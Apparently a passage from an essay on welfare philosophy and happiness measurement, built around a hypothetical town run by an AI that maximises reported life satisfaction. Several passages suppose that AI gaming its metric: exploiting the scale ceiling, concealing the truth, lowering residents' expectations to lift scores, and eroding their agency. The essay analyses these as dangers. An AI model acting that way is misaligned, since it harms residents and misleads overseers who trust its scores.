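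Weijers objected that this version replaces one bias with another, since life in the machine is now the familiar one. He wrote a scenario about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with most of his best experiences in the machine. Respondents chose what would be best for Boris. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) changed the scenario so that Boris would be equally happy either way. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) asked American adults about their own lives, and asked a second group to suppose that their family and friends had already entered machines.

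| Scenario | Experiment | Favoured the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original offer | Weijers, 79 students | 16% |
| Already inside, real life undescribed | De Brigard, 24 students | 46% |
| Already inside, real life in prison | De Brigard, 24 students | 87% |
| Already inside, real life rich in Monaco | De Brigard, 24 students | 50% |
| Boris, machine far more enjoyable | Weijers, students | 54.5% |
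| Boris, equally happy either way | Rowland, 81 online workers | 10% |
| Own life, machine far more enjoyable | Weijers, 140 online workers | 42% |
| Own life, family and friends already in machines | Weijers, 101 online workers | 68% |

Preferring a machine to prison is unsurprising. The Monaco result is more informative, because half the students turned down a real life of wealth and success. The exact figures mean little, though, because each student in De Brigard's groups counts for about four percentage points.

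Attachment to the familiar explains only part of the roughly 40-point gap between Nozick's offer and the Boris scenario. According to Weijers, about 16 points came from removing distractions from the story, 12 from choosing for a stranger, and 12 from splitting Boris's past evenly between the two lives. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken attachment to the familiar, so that attachment probably accounts for between 12 and 24 points in total. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that risk aversion may affect the answers.

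Rowland's result shows that most people give reality some weight, since they choose it when they would be equally happy either way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* severely criticises the survey because respondents could not answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland had asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality wrote that it made no difference. A subtler objection is that anyone slightly unsure about hedonism should choose reality, just in case, when they would lose no happiness by doing so. Together, the experiments suggest that people value contact with reality, but many would give it up for enough pleasure.

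It is doubtful how far this applies to the town, where the buses, clinics and residents' marriages are real. If people refuse the machine largely to keep their relationships, as the rise from 42 to 68 per cent suggests, they may not object to the town.

Weijers changed the scenario between two rounds of surveys in a way that bears more directly on agency. In the 2011 version, people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, and 60 per cent of students (75 of 124) thought Boris should choose it. In the 2012 version, people in the machine only felt as if they made autonomous decisions, and 54.5 per cent thought he should choose it. The two groups were different students, and chance could easily produce a six-point gap. The comparison gives no sign that people care much about real choice when they would still feel that they were choosing and life would be far more enjoyable.

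But such surveys can't establish what is good for people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most people value wealth, but that this doesn't make those who don't mistaken. A widespread preference for reality would at most be evidence that reality matters, and only if no bias explained the preference better.

### Adaptive preferences and paternalism

Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. On Elster's account, the fox's preference changes without his awareness, and the change relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. A planner who counts only preferences would see no loss in keeping the grapes from him. But the fox dislikes them because he can't have them, so his dislike is a poor reason for withholding them.

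Elster's definition depends on how a preference arose, not on whether its object is good. Two mothers in the town might both stop wanting a say over schools, one because she compared the system's placements with her own choices and found them better, the other because nobody offered her a say. Only the second mother has an adaptive preference by this definition, yet both may rate their lives a 9.

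The economist Amartya Sen raised the same problem about poverty. He describes hungry, ill and homeless people who still rate their happiness highly because they have learned "to take pleasure in small mercies" (quoted by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*). He therefore proposed judging lives by capabilities, meaning what people are really able to do and be. Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of central capabilities and distrusts a preference for going without one of them when it results from injustice, ignorance or unreflective habit.

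People's reported happiness can also recover while their preferences stay the same. For example, some patients who report normal happiness would still give up years of life to be healthy.

Sen's description does not fit the residents well, because they have homes, good clinics and plenty to eat. By Serene Khader's definition, as Robeyns sets it out, a preference is adaptive only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would not have formed in better ones. A comfortable parent's wish to leave school placements to the system may meet none of these criteria. Anyone who calls it adaptive has to argue that choosing for oneself is part of basic flourishing, which is the point in dispute.

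The evidence is mixed on how common adaptation is. Tania Burchardt studied British people born in 1970 and found that, among those free to stay in full-time education at 16, past disadvantage strongly influenced who stayed. David Clark reviewed work on poor countries and found only limited support for the idea that people adapt to deprivation.

Some critics call this reasoning paternalistic because it lets outsiders overrule people for their own good. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Amartya Sen as Paternalist* makes this objection to Sen, who doubts the liberal view that people's choices are a reasonable guide to what they value. Qizilbash, in *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism*, warns that theories which count only properly formed desires may encourage policies that override the desires people actually have. Adapting one's desires also has defenders as old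 as the Stoics, who thought it wise to want only what lies within one's power. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, observes that few critics would disregard adapted preferences altogether.

Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, accepts that her list of capabilities conflicts with what many women have said they want. She defends it by arguing that governments should make capabilities available without requiring anyone to use them, so a woman could keep to a traditional role but would have an alternative. She concedes that some conflict remains, because her idea of choice assumes more critical reasoning than many people use in their lives.

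Khader also lists mistakes that outsiders make when they diagnose adaptive preferences. They blame a person's psychology for what is really an effect of her circumstances, fail to recognise unfamiliar ways of living well, or overlook that she deliberately traded one good for another. The town's parents could easily have made such a trade, giving up their say in return for better placements.

The charge is even more serious for an AI. If the council told the system to discount adaptive preferences, the system would decide whose answers counted, and residents would have less power than before. Nussbaum's approach avoids this by leaving school choice open to any parent who wants it. If some parents never use it, that is cause for alarm only if they can't.

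### Boredom and repetition

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, imagines an optimiser that has almost all human values except the preference for variety. It finds one superb experience and replays it for ever. He uses the example to argue that a future can lose nearly everything of worth if the values shaping it are missing just one component.

Suppose an objective adds up the quality of separate moments, and the best possible moment scores 10 while the next best scores 9.9. Replacing the best with the next best lowers the total by 0.1, so the optimiser never does it unless repetition itself lowers the score. Ordinary people get bored, so repetition does lower their scores. A town that maximises satisfaction therefore has some variety even if its objective doesn't mention it, as long as its residents can still be bored.

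Critics of the argument reply that any good optimiser has reasons to try new things, because it might find something better. Yudkowsky answers that such a system explores only to find the best option. Once further search is no longer worthwhile, it repeats what it found, whereas people go on wanting new things even when the old ones were excellent. How much this difference matters depends on how long the search remains worthwhile, which might be a very long time in a world as large as this one.

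An AI could prevent boredom without removing people's capacity to feel it. *Against Against Boredom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a world could contain enough interesting things to keep people from being bored. On this view, removing the capacity for boredom would improve people's feelings but not their well-being.

The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that there could be enough interesting things to fill an endless life. His essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973) discusses a woman in a Karel Čapek play whom an elixir has kept at age 42 for 300 years. She is bored, cold and indifferent, and finally refuses another dose. Williams argues that everything that could happen to someone of her particular character, and mean something to her, has already happened. If her character changed enough to make life fresh again, it would be unclear why the woman she is now should care about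 that future.

Like Elpidorou, Williams thinks boredom is informative. He treats it as close to perception, since it can show people how little their surroundings offer them.

John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that many pleasures are repeatable. Some experiences are worth having only once, such as climbing a mountain just to prove that you can. Others, such as good food, music, sex and prayer, can stay rewarding if they are spaced out. An endless life could mix them, and some dull stretches would not make it worthless, any more than they do an ordinary life. The town's residents will live for only eighty or ninety years, so Fischer's reply seems enough to show that a high and lasting score need not involve tedium.

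Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a civilisation whose technology can easily alter minds. Boredom would be among the easier problems to solve, because people could change their brains so that they never felt it. Bostrom distinguishes boredom from a lack of interestingness, which is a property of what a person is doing or living through. Someone could be fascinated by a life that contains nothing interesting. Eliminating boredom would not settle how interesting people's lives were, or whether this matters apart from how they feel.

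*Is pleasure all that is good about experience?* (2019) defends the view that novelty, compassion and aesthetic value can add to welfare alongside pleasure. On this view, replaying one perfect afternoon would be worse than living through many different ones, even if the person enjoyed each equally. A strict hedonist would disagree, but someone who thinks that only experience counts could accept it. Asking the person whether they enjoyed yesterday would not reveal the loss, because they did enjoy it.

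### Purpose when nothing depends on you

Marinescu's *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article* summarises two threats, described in John Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019), that arise when machines take over human work. The severance problem is that people's activities no longer have much effect on the world, which undermines their sense of achievement. The agency problem is that people lose opportunities to contribute something of value to others and to exercise their virtues.

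The agency problem is narrower than a general loss of agency, because a resident could have many choices about her own life even if nobody needed anything she did. Danaher describes a separate autonomy problem, in which systems filter people's options and manipulate them. This is closer to what happened to the parents.

Marinescu offers a partial answer through Hirayama, the hero of the film *Perfect Days*, who cleans public toilets with great care, photographs trees and helps a lost child. She argues that his life has meaning because of his attitude and his service to others, not because of his particular job. But Hirayama's work makes a difference, even if a small one, so her argument would be harder to apply to a town where a machine cleaned the toilets better and found the child sooner.

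In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits argued that games could fill a life in which nothing needed doing. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but accepts rules that forbid the easy way, because there would be no golf without them. In Suits's utopia, machines supply everything people need, so anyone who builds a house or solves a scientific problem by hand is choosing an unnecessary obstacle. Games would provide challenge, skill and real achievement.

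Suits saw a difficulty with his own answer. Towards the end of the book, the Grasshopper fears that most people could not bear to learn that they were only playing, because they need to believe they are doing something useful. An objective based on satisfaction would detect that distress, which would give the system a reason to prevent it by hiding the truth. Residents might then work hard for years at jobs the system had invented.

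Bostrom thinks people could give themselves purposes. They might adopt a goal that only their own effort could achieve, or promise a friend to finish something without a machine's help. The friend's wishes would then give them a reason to do something that no machine could do for them.

Such arrangements address the worry about purpose better than the worry about power. A resident who devotes herself to chess may win tournaments that matter to her and have no difficulty getting up in the morning, but her choices within the game give her no influence over the roads, the schools or the rules that everyone has to live by.

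### One flaw in an otherwise pleasant future

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue more broadly that a future of abundance, in which people are free and happy, could still lose most of its potential value through a single moral mistake. For example, its society might mistreat digital minds that can suffer, or leave most of the available resources unused. Residents might notice nothing wrong, just as people in rich countries today can live well while farmed animals suffer in vast numbers.

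Part of the case is that value may behave like a product of several factors rather than a sum. If five factors are each at 90 per cent of their best level, their product is 59 per cent of its maximum. If four are at their best level and the fifth is at 10 per cent, the product is 10 per cent.

The earlier worked example added happiness and agency together, and a town that started with 2 units of each gained slightly from maximising happiness. If the two are multiplied instead, maximising happiness reduces that town's value from 4 to zero. A town that started with 3 units of each falls from 9 to zero, and its value drops below 9 once happiness passes 92 per cent of its maximum.

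The argument therefore depends mainly on the assumption that the values of different goods multiply, which is hard to believe in its pure form. It implies that a happy, healthy life without agency is worth nothing. Nagel's example suggests otherwise. The injured man has suffered a terrible loss, but a contented infant in the same state has a life worth protecting. It seems more plausible that losing one good makes the others less valuable without cancelling them.

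MacAskill and Moorhouse also ask which moral views imply that near-best futures are rare, and call these views "fussy". If value grows in proportion to resources without limit, a future has to use nearly all its resources in nearly the best way to come close to the maximum. Views that put a ceiling on value can be less fussy, but may still be fussy if they count harms separately from goods.

According to a reply on behalf of the series in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best achievable value could still be the present world with all the pain removed. A town could therefore fall far short of the best and be an excellent place to live, so the argument is mainly about missed opportunities, not about residents becoming worse off. A reader commenting on *How hard to achieve is eutopia* raises another doubt, that people may disagree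 about what is best only because humanity has not yet thought the question through.

### Which of the three harms people feel

The theories differ most on losses that don't affect people's experience. The table lists felt and unfelt cases of boredom and lost agency separately.

| Harm | Hedonism | Desire theories | Objective-list theories | Visible in a measure of affect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt boredom | Harm | Harm, because the person wants something else to do | Harm if enjoyment or absorbing activity is listed | Yes |
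| A monotonous life with boredom dulled | No harm | Harm only if the person still wants variety | Harm if novelty or achievement is listed | No |
| Anomie | Harm so far as it hurts | Harm, because desires outrun what could satisfy them | Harm if shared purpose or belonging is listed | Partly |
| Lost agency that people resent | Harm | Harm | Harm if autonomy is listed | Yes |
| Lost agency that nobody feels | No harm | Harm only if people still want to decide | Harm if autonomy is listed | No |

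Felt boredom should lower reported affect unless something dulls it, but anomie is harder to classify. The frustration it causes should also lower reported affect, yet Durkheim inferred anomie from suicide rates rather than from self-reports. Anomie may also make ratings harder to compare over time, because in a town without settled standards, someone who answers 7 in two successive months may be using a different idea of what is enough each time.

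If people do not feel a loss of agency at all, a hedonist will say that it does not harm them. Neither surveys nor thought experiments have settled whether the hedonist is right, so a town may have to act without knowing.

In the worked example, even a small chance that agency matters changes the best plan. Suppose the council thinks a unit of agency is worth either as much as a unit of happiness or nothing. If it gives the first view a probability of 50 per cent, the best plan stops at 88 per cent of maximum happiness and keeps 2.7 units of agency. At 10 per cent, the plan stops at about 98 per cent of maximum happiness and keeps almost 0.9 units. The calculation assumes that different theories of welfare can share one scale, which many philosophers doubt. If they can, the council should let the system take all the residents' agency only if the council is at least about 95 per cent sure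 that agency is worthless.

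## Studies of what happiness scales fail to record

Even if the council decides that only residents' satisfaction with their own lives matters, it can't observe that satisfaction. It sees only a number from 0 to 10, which people typically choose in about ten seconds. Economists call the process of choosing that number the reporting function. Fabian (2021), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, compares it to marking schoolwork. Two teachers can agree on how good an essay is, yet the stricter one gives it a lower mark. A fall in satisfaction can therefore go unreported even when everyone answers honestly.

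### The ceiling

If residents answer in whole numbers, an average of 9.3 means that at least 30 per cent of them, or 6,000 people, answer 10, because everyone else answers 9 or lower. Those 6,000 can't report any further improvement because the scale stops at 10.

People at the top of a happiness scale may be unable to report a loss. Suppose a mother's satisfaction would be 12 if a ten-point scale went that high. If she loses her say over schools and drops to 10.5, she still answers 10. A neighbour who dropped by the same amount from 8 would lower his answer. The AI therefore has a reason to sacrifice the mother's satisfaction above 10, because the scale doesn't measure it.

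This assumes that people can be more satisfied than a 10 allows. Other people may change what their answers mean before they reach 10. Fabian describes someone who moves from 7 to 8 as her life improves and sees that she will soon run out of numbers. She may also be reluctant to claim that she has the best life possible. So she keeps answering 8, which gradually comes to mean a more satisfying life than it used to.

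Fabian suggests that this might explain why average life satisfaction in rich countries rarely gets above 8. Statistical tests also suggest that answers near the top of the scale respond little to differences in satisfaction. But the averages would also stall if lives had stopped getting better.

### Rankings that depend on the spacing

Averaging happiness scores assumes that every step on the scale represents the same amount of satisfaction. If everyone in one group answers 7, while half of another group answer 4 and half answer 9, the averages are 7 and 6.5, so the first group looks happier. But if a reported 9 stands for 11 on a scale with equal steps, the second group's average is 7.5 and the ranking reverses.

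Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that researchers can almost never rule out such a reversal without strong extra assumptions. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, show that a ranking survives any stretching of the scale only if, for every number on it, the same group has at least as large a share of people answering that number or higher. The example fails this test because the first group has a larger share at 5 or above and the second has a larger share at 8 or above. Bond and Lang note that real groups in large samples almost always fail it too.

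The problem arises even if everyone translates their happiness into survey answers in the same way, and Bond and Lang's tests reject that assumption too. They re-examined nine areas of happiness research and reversed the standard results using transformations they considered plausible. For example, whether men have become happier relative to women depends on whether happiness follows a symmetrical bell curve or has a long tail of very happy people.

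The town's rise from 7.4 to 9.3 would be hard to turn into a fall by reinterpreting the scale. If everyone answered 7 or 8 in the first year, and six years later 93 per cent answered 10 and 7 per cent answered 0, the town would be worse off on average only if a reported 0 really stood for less than −27.

The last tenth of a point is much less reliable. Suppose that one year 80 per cent of residents answer 9 and 20 per cent answer 10, an average of 9.2. The next year 55 per cent answer 10, 40 per cent answer 9 and 5 per cent, or 1,000 people, answer 4. The average rises to 9.3, but if an answer of 4 represents a true level below 2, the town is worse off. An AI close to its maximum works with gains of this size, so uneven spacing between points on the scale matters more to it than to a government comparing rich and poor countries.

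### How evenly people use the scale

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, defend the scores by showing that they predict what people do. Using surveys that followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia for 20 years or more, they tested whether people's satisfaction with their job, home, partner or health predicted a job change, house move, separation or hospital stay the following year. In nine of twelve comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted these events better than a set of facts such as income, education and marital status. Most of the margins were narrow.

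The chance of leaving also fell fairly steadily with each extra point of satisfaction. If it falls steadily with real satisfaction too, the steps on the scale must be roughly equal. The scores are clearly not arbitrary, but Kaiser and Oswald studied satisfaction with parts of life rather than life as a whole, and only dissatisfaction that people felt and could act on. A parent who no longer thinks about school placements has no such dissatisfaction, so this evidence can't show whether her score has missed a loss.

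*A Happy Probability* (2024) recommends asking how close the steps on a happiness scale are to equal, rather than whether they are equal. Kaiser and Lepinteur measure this with an index that runs from 0, when all steps are the same size, to 1, when the whole difference lies in a single step. They recruited 1,268 British adults and estimated the index in four ways.

| Test | Index |
|---|---|
| Ask half the sample to treat the steps as equal, then compare their answers with the rest | 0.105 |
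| Compare people's ratings of how tall they are with their height | 0.111 |
| Compare people's ratings of how heavy they are with their weight | 0.151 |
| Ask people to show the gaps between the numbers with sliders | 0.105 |

On the slider test, 42 per cent of people indicated that the steps on their scale were equal. Kaiser and Lepinteur conclude that most people's scales are only mildly uneven, and they treat values up to 0.15 as plausible. The tests gave different results about where the unevenness lies. Results from the slider test suggested that the lowest steps were slightly wider than the others, while those from the height test suggested that the highest ones were.

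Even mild unevenness in how people use the scale could reverse the town's last tenth of a point. If 0, 9 and 10 stay in place, 4 moves down to 2 and the other numbers are spaced evenly between those four, the index is about 0.14. No test shows that people use the scale this way, but none of the four index values is low enough to rule it out.

*Measuring the intensity of emotions* reports experiments in which most people's direct ratings of emotions departed from an equal-step scale that the researchers had worked out indirectly. For pleasure and disgust, the ratings still correlated with the scale at about 0.8 on average, though the correlation was much weaker for some people.

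Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 72 economics papers on wellbeing, which contained 28,513 estimates. If the scale could be stretched in any way, about 60 per cent of the estimates could change sign, so that something that had appeared to make people happier would appear to make them less happy. If only plausible stretching was allowed, the share fell to 18 per cent, and almost none of those estimates were statistically significant. Bond and Lang's objection is therefore correct in principle but rarely overturns a clear finding about whether something is good or bad for people.

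The relative sizes of effects are much less reliable. Plausible stretching of the scale can change the amount of income needed to make up for unemployment by a factor of ten. This is a serious problem for an AI that maximises satisfaction, because it has to decide how much of one thing to give up for another. It could know that both jobs and income matter and still sacrifice far too much of one. Unlike random error, a wrong exchange rate would bias every decision in the same direction.

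### When a score changes its meaning

Scale norming, in which people come to mean something different by the same number, is harder to deal with because it can affect the whole town at once. Fabian's main example is Stillman and colleagues' study of Tongans who entered a visa lottery to move to New Zealand, which about one applicant in ten won. Two to five years later, the researchers asked winners and losers to place themselves on a ladder running from the poorest people to the richest. The winners had higher incomes but placed themselves no higher than the losers did. But when asked which rung they had been on in Tonga, the winners chose one 0.75 rungs lower on average. They seem to have moved up the ladder while changing their idea of what each rung meant.

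Ratings can conceal a loss as well as a gain. Fabian describes a man having chemotherapy who said that gardening, his hobby, had become very difficult and that his leisure was limited "quite a bit". Four weeks later he could no longer garden at all and was reading instead, but he said his leisure was limited only "a little". The ratings alone would have recorded the loss of his hobby as an improvement. He may have discovered that he liked reading just as much, and panel studies of adaptation offer evidence on how often such recoveries are real.

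To see how common scale norming is, Fabian asked 278 master's students and 1,050 other Australians to graph their life satisfaction over the past ten years. They also rated their lives now and gave the rating they would have given ten years earlier. For 13.6 per cent, the ratings did not fit the graph. Some drew a big change but gave nearly the same rating twice, and others drew a rise but gave ratings that fell, or the reverse.

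Poor memory is an unlikely explanation, because people relied on the same memories for both tasks. Carelessness is more plausible, and Fabian accepts that the experiment can't prove that anyone's scale changed. Only 20 people (1.5 per cent) drew a very large change while giving identical ratings. Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues have since used long interviews to study how people arrive at their answers (*Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales*, 2024).

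### Correcting for scale norming

Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, correct for scale norming by using people's memories. Their model is

reported score = (actual satisfaction − *k*) / *d*.

Here *k* is how far the worst life people can imagine has moved up, and *d* is the factor by which the distance from the worst life to the best has stretched. At first *k* is 0 and *d* is 1, so an actual satisfaction of 8 gives a score of 8. If *d* rises to 1.1, the same satisfaction gives a score of 7.3. If *k* rises to 2 instead, the score is 6.

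One year's scores can't reveal *k* or *d*, so Prati and Senik also use people's ratings of their lives in the past. Ukrainians gave their lives an average score of 4.66 in 2018 and 4.67 in 2023, during the full-scale Russian invasion. But when asked in 2023 to rate their lives as of five years earlier, they gave an average of 6.56. They presumably used the same scale for both 2023 answers, which implies that their lives had become 1.89 points worse. Prati and Senik add 0.12 because people tend to underrate their past, making the fall about two points.

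The size of the correction depends on whether the scale shifts as a whole or only stretches or shrinks. The table shows results for both cases, measured on the scale people used in a base year (the first period shown for the United States and Ukraine, 2016 for France and 2022 for Germany).

| Country and period | Reported | Corrected, scale stretches or shrinks | Corrected, scale shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
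| United States, 1959–63 | 6.59 | 6.59 | 6.59 |
| United States, 2004–08 | 7.11 | 17.21 | 12.68 |
| Germany, 2019 | 7.61 | 7.30 | 7.30 |
| Germany, 2020 | 7.69 | 6.71 | 6.71 |
| France, 2019 | 6.60 | 6.72 | 6.72 |
| France, 2020 | 6.72 | 6.61 | 6.61 |
| Ukraine, 2018 | 4.66 | 4.66 | 4.66 |
| Ukraine, 2023 | 4.67 | 3.26 | 2.66 |

Reported satisfaction rose in France and Germany in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, but it fell once corrected for changes in how people interpreted the scale. Prati and Senik think people had lowered their idea of the best life available to them. In the United States, reported satisfaction stayed fairly flat, while the corrected figures rose steeply.

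In the same model, a change of scale alone could account for the town's entire improvement. If *d* fell from 1 to 0.8, or the whole scale shifted down by 1.9 points, an unchanged satisfaction of 7.4 would produce an average score of 9.3. Prati and Senik estimate a larger change for Ukraine on both versions, with *d* at about 0.7 or a shift of 2.0.

Better services would normally raise people's expectations, in which case a score of 9.3 would understate how much their lives had improved. The score would overstate the improvement only if residents came to expect less of life, for example because they no longer thought a good life could include governing themselves. An AI that influenced what residents compared their lives with could unintentionally raise its score by lowering their expectations.

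The main objection to the correction is that people misremember how happy they were. Prati and Senik found earlier that happy people exaggerate how much their lives have improved, while unhappy people exaggerate how much theirs have got worse. Ukrainians in 2023 may therefore have remembered 2018 as better than it was. Prati and Senik's adjustment for memory doesn't address this. It is based on asking 1,647 Americans to rate their lives twice, two weeks apart, and it assumes that the average error stays the same over five years.

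The two pandemic estimates also differ, possibly because of memory. The French rated 2019 during 2020, and the corrected fall is 0.11 points. The Germans looked back from 2022, and their corrected fall is 0.59. The pandemic may have affected Germans more, but hindsight could also have made 2020 seem worse.

Prati and Senik show that the corrected scores fit people's own accounts better than the raw scores do. In a British sample of 990, people's answers about whether they were more satisfied than a year before correlated at 0.34 with changes in the raw score, and at 0.53 or 0.60 with changes in the corrected scores. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the correction and the comparison both rely on people's memories of the previous year, so the same errors could appear in both. The corrected scores also fitted life events such as marriage and unemployment somewhat better, which is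 more independent evidence.

Prati and Senik expect the truth to lie between the raw scores, which are right only if nobody's scale changes, and the corrected scores, which are right only if nobody adapts. They therefore do not conclude that American happiness doubled. For Ukraine, even a quarter of the larger correction would mean a fall of half a point that the published average did not show.

### Calibration questions

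Another approach is to have everyone rate the same thing. Daniel Benjamin, with Cooper, Heffetz and colleagues, has proposed using calibration questions to adjust for differences in how people use the scale. Suppose a man and a woman read descriptions of a hard life and a comfortable one. He rates them 2 and 8, and she rates them 4 and 9. A gap of 5 points on her scale matches a gap of 6 on his, so if she rates her own life 8, the equivalent on his scale is 2 + (8 − 4) × 6/5, or 6.8.

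Earlier studies that used short descriptions of imaginary people found that such adjustments can matter. In one that Fabian cites, which covered ten European countries, the adjustment moved Denmark from first place in life satisfaction to fifth. In another, it eliminated a gap between Dutch and American satisfaction with income.

Calibration questions could also reveal changes over time in how people use the scale. If residents rated the same described life 6 in the first year and 8 in the sixth, they would have become more generous in their ratings. The method works only if people understand the description in the same way each time. If the description didn't mention who makes the decisions, the ratings would also reveal little about how residents now regard losing the power to make them.

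### Choosing less happiness

Even a perfect measure of happiness would leave something out if people also want other things. Prati and Senik cite a 2012 study by Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones, who found that maximising happiness accounted for only 80 per cent of people's choices. They concluded that people do not pursue happiness alone, at least as surveys measure it, although it is a "uniquely important" part of what they want.

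If the town's AI always selected the option that would make a resident happier, it would go against the resident's own choice about one time in five. Some of those choices may be mistakes that the resident would be glad to avoid, while others may reflect goods that a happiness score omits. The 80 per cent figure doesn't identify those goods, so it can't show that people would give up happiness to keep control of their lives.

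The effect of having children shows how hard it is to tell a good that the scale omits from a faulty measurement. In German data from the 1980s, life satisfaction fell by 0.15 points on average when people had a child. Parents might be accepting less happiness for something they value more. But after Prati and Senik's correction, the effect became a rise of 0.20 points, or 0.05 if the whole scale had shifted. This would mean that parents became more satisfied and also started to expect more of life. However, the corrected effect shrinks, and may even reverse, if people's memories are more biased than Prati and Senik assume. An AI working from the raw scores would have a reason to discourage people from having children, whichever explanation is right.

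### How many answers it takes to detect a small fall

Suppose every resident reports a loss accurately. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of *δ* between two separate samples, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a survey needs

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

people in each sample, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the answers. Fabian's respondents had a standard deviation of 2.0. At that level, detecting a fall of 0.05 points takes about 25,000 people per sample. A typical poll of 1,000 has a standard error of about 0.06 points, which is larger than the fall itself.

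Average life satisfaction can fall only slightly during major events. According to *The Great Recession and subjective well-being*, the British average fell from 5.24 on a seven-point scale in 2006–07 to 5.18 in 2009–10, after the financial crisis. The survey was large enough for the difference to be statistically significant, but a small poll would probably have missed it.

The town asks the same people every month, so lasting differences between them cancel out. Fabian notes that when people answer the question again within two weeks, their two answers correlate at between 0.5 and 0.7. With a correlation of 0.6, the town would need about 10,000 people to detect a fall of 0.05. With all 20,000 taking part, it could detect a fall of about 0.035, equivalent to 140 people each losing five points.

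If each of the forty people who used the closed day centre lost five points, the average would fall by only 0.01. If quicker repairs also added 0.02 points to the average, it would rise by 0.01 overall, and a larger survey would only measure that rise more precisely. Surveying the forty people separately would reveal the loss because, by the formula, a few answers are enough to detect a fall that large.

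Adding up the scores also treats each point as worth the same to everyone. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* points out that researchers seldom justify this assumption. A move from 6 to 7 may matter more to one person than to another.

A larger sample reduces the error from people answering carelessly or on a bad day, but not the errors caused by the scale's ceiling, the unequal steps between its points or a change in what the numbers mean. With 20,000 answers, random error in the town's average is about 0.03 points either way, while a change of scale like the one Prati and Senik estimate for Ukraine would move the average by about two points.

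## Population surveys of income, satisfaction, meaning and suicide

Many countries have grown much richer without their people reporting that they are much happier. This is evidence that income is a poor welfare objective, but the town's AI already maximises reported satisfaction, the measure that reveals income's shortcomings. The AI has a problem only if satisfaction rises while something else people value, such as a sense of purpose, declines. Economists have argued about income and satisfaction for fifty years, but there is much less research on what satisfaction might miss.

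### What the Easterlin paradox states

Richard Easterlin, the first economist to study happiness data, described the paradox in 1974. As *The Easterlin Paradox* (Easterlin and O’Connor, 2025) now defines it, richer people and countries are happier at any given time, but countries whose economies grow faster over the long run do not gain happiness any faster. Happiness here means people's ratings of their lives as a whole, not their moods.

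The paradox is compatible with rising happiness, which most countries have seen, and with short-term effects of the economy. American happiness fell to its lowest recorded level in the recession of 2007–09 and then improved with the economy. Testing the paradox requires comparing countries to see whether happiness rises more in those whose economies grow more. One country where income and happiness both rise for decades doesn't refute it, because the two could be rising for separate reasons.

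Easterlin and his co-author calculate the average annual growth in income per person and the average annual change in happiness for each of 67 countries between 1981 and 2019. The happiness figures come from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, which ask people to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 10.

| Group | Countries | Income growth per year | Change in satisfaction per year | Average period |
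|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formerly communist, surveyed only during recovery | 13 | 5.1% | +0.092 | 22 years |
| Formerly communist, surveyed through collapse and recovery | 10 | 2.9% | +0.036 | 29 years |
| Less developed | 21 | 4.2% | +0.024 | 24 years |
| Developed | 23 | 2.3% | +0.002 | 31 years |

In the developed countries, income roughly doubled over the period while satisfaction rose by about 0.06 points.

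Easterlin and O'Connor leave the first group out of their main test because surveys there began near the end of an economic collapse or after it, so they recorded only the rebound. In the other 54 countries, each extra percentage point of annual growth was associated with an extra 0.001 points of satisfaction a year. At that rate, a country growing one percentage point faster would need 1,000 years to gain one extra point of satisfaction. The same gain would take 500 years in 96 countries covered by the Gallup World Poll, which has a shorter record.

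These estimates are less precise than they appear. The first has a standard error of 0.002, so the true figure could plausibly be as high as 0.005. In that case, doubling a country's income would raise satisfaction by about a third of a point, a small but worthwhile gain.

The usual explanation is social comparison. A worker who gets a pay rise feels better off than her neighbours, but not if they all get the same rise. O’Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, adds that growth can bring pollution, congestion and weaker social ties, which offset its benefits. He cites research in which happiness was more likely to rise with growth where inequality was stable or falling and social ties did not weaken.

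Scale norming could also explain part of the paradox, as Prati and Senik's corrected American scores suggest.

### The case that growth does raise happiness

The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers have disputed the Easterlin paradox since 2008. Stevenson restates their case with newer data in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*. Across countries in the Gallup World Poll, average life satisfaction in 2019–21 correlated at roughly 0.8 with the logarithm of income per person. In a logarithmic relationship, each doubling of income goes with about the same gain in satisfaction, so an extra dollar matters less to the rich.

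The same percentage increase in income also goes with a similar gain in satisfaction within each of the 25 largest countries. This counts against the view that satisfaction depends only on how people's income compares with their neighbours', because income should then matter a lot within a country and little between countries.

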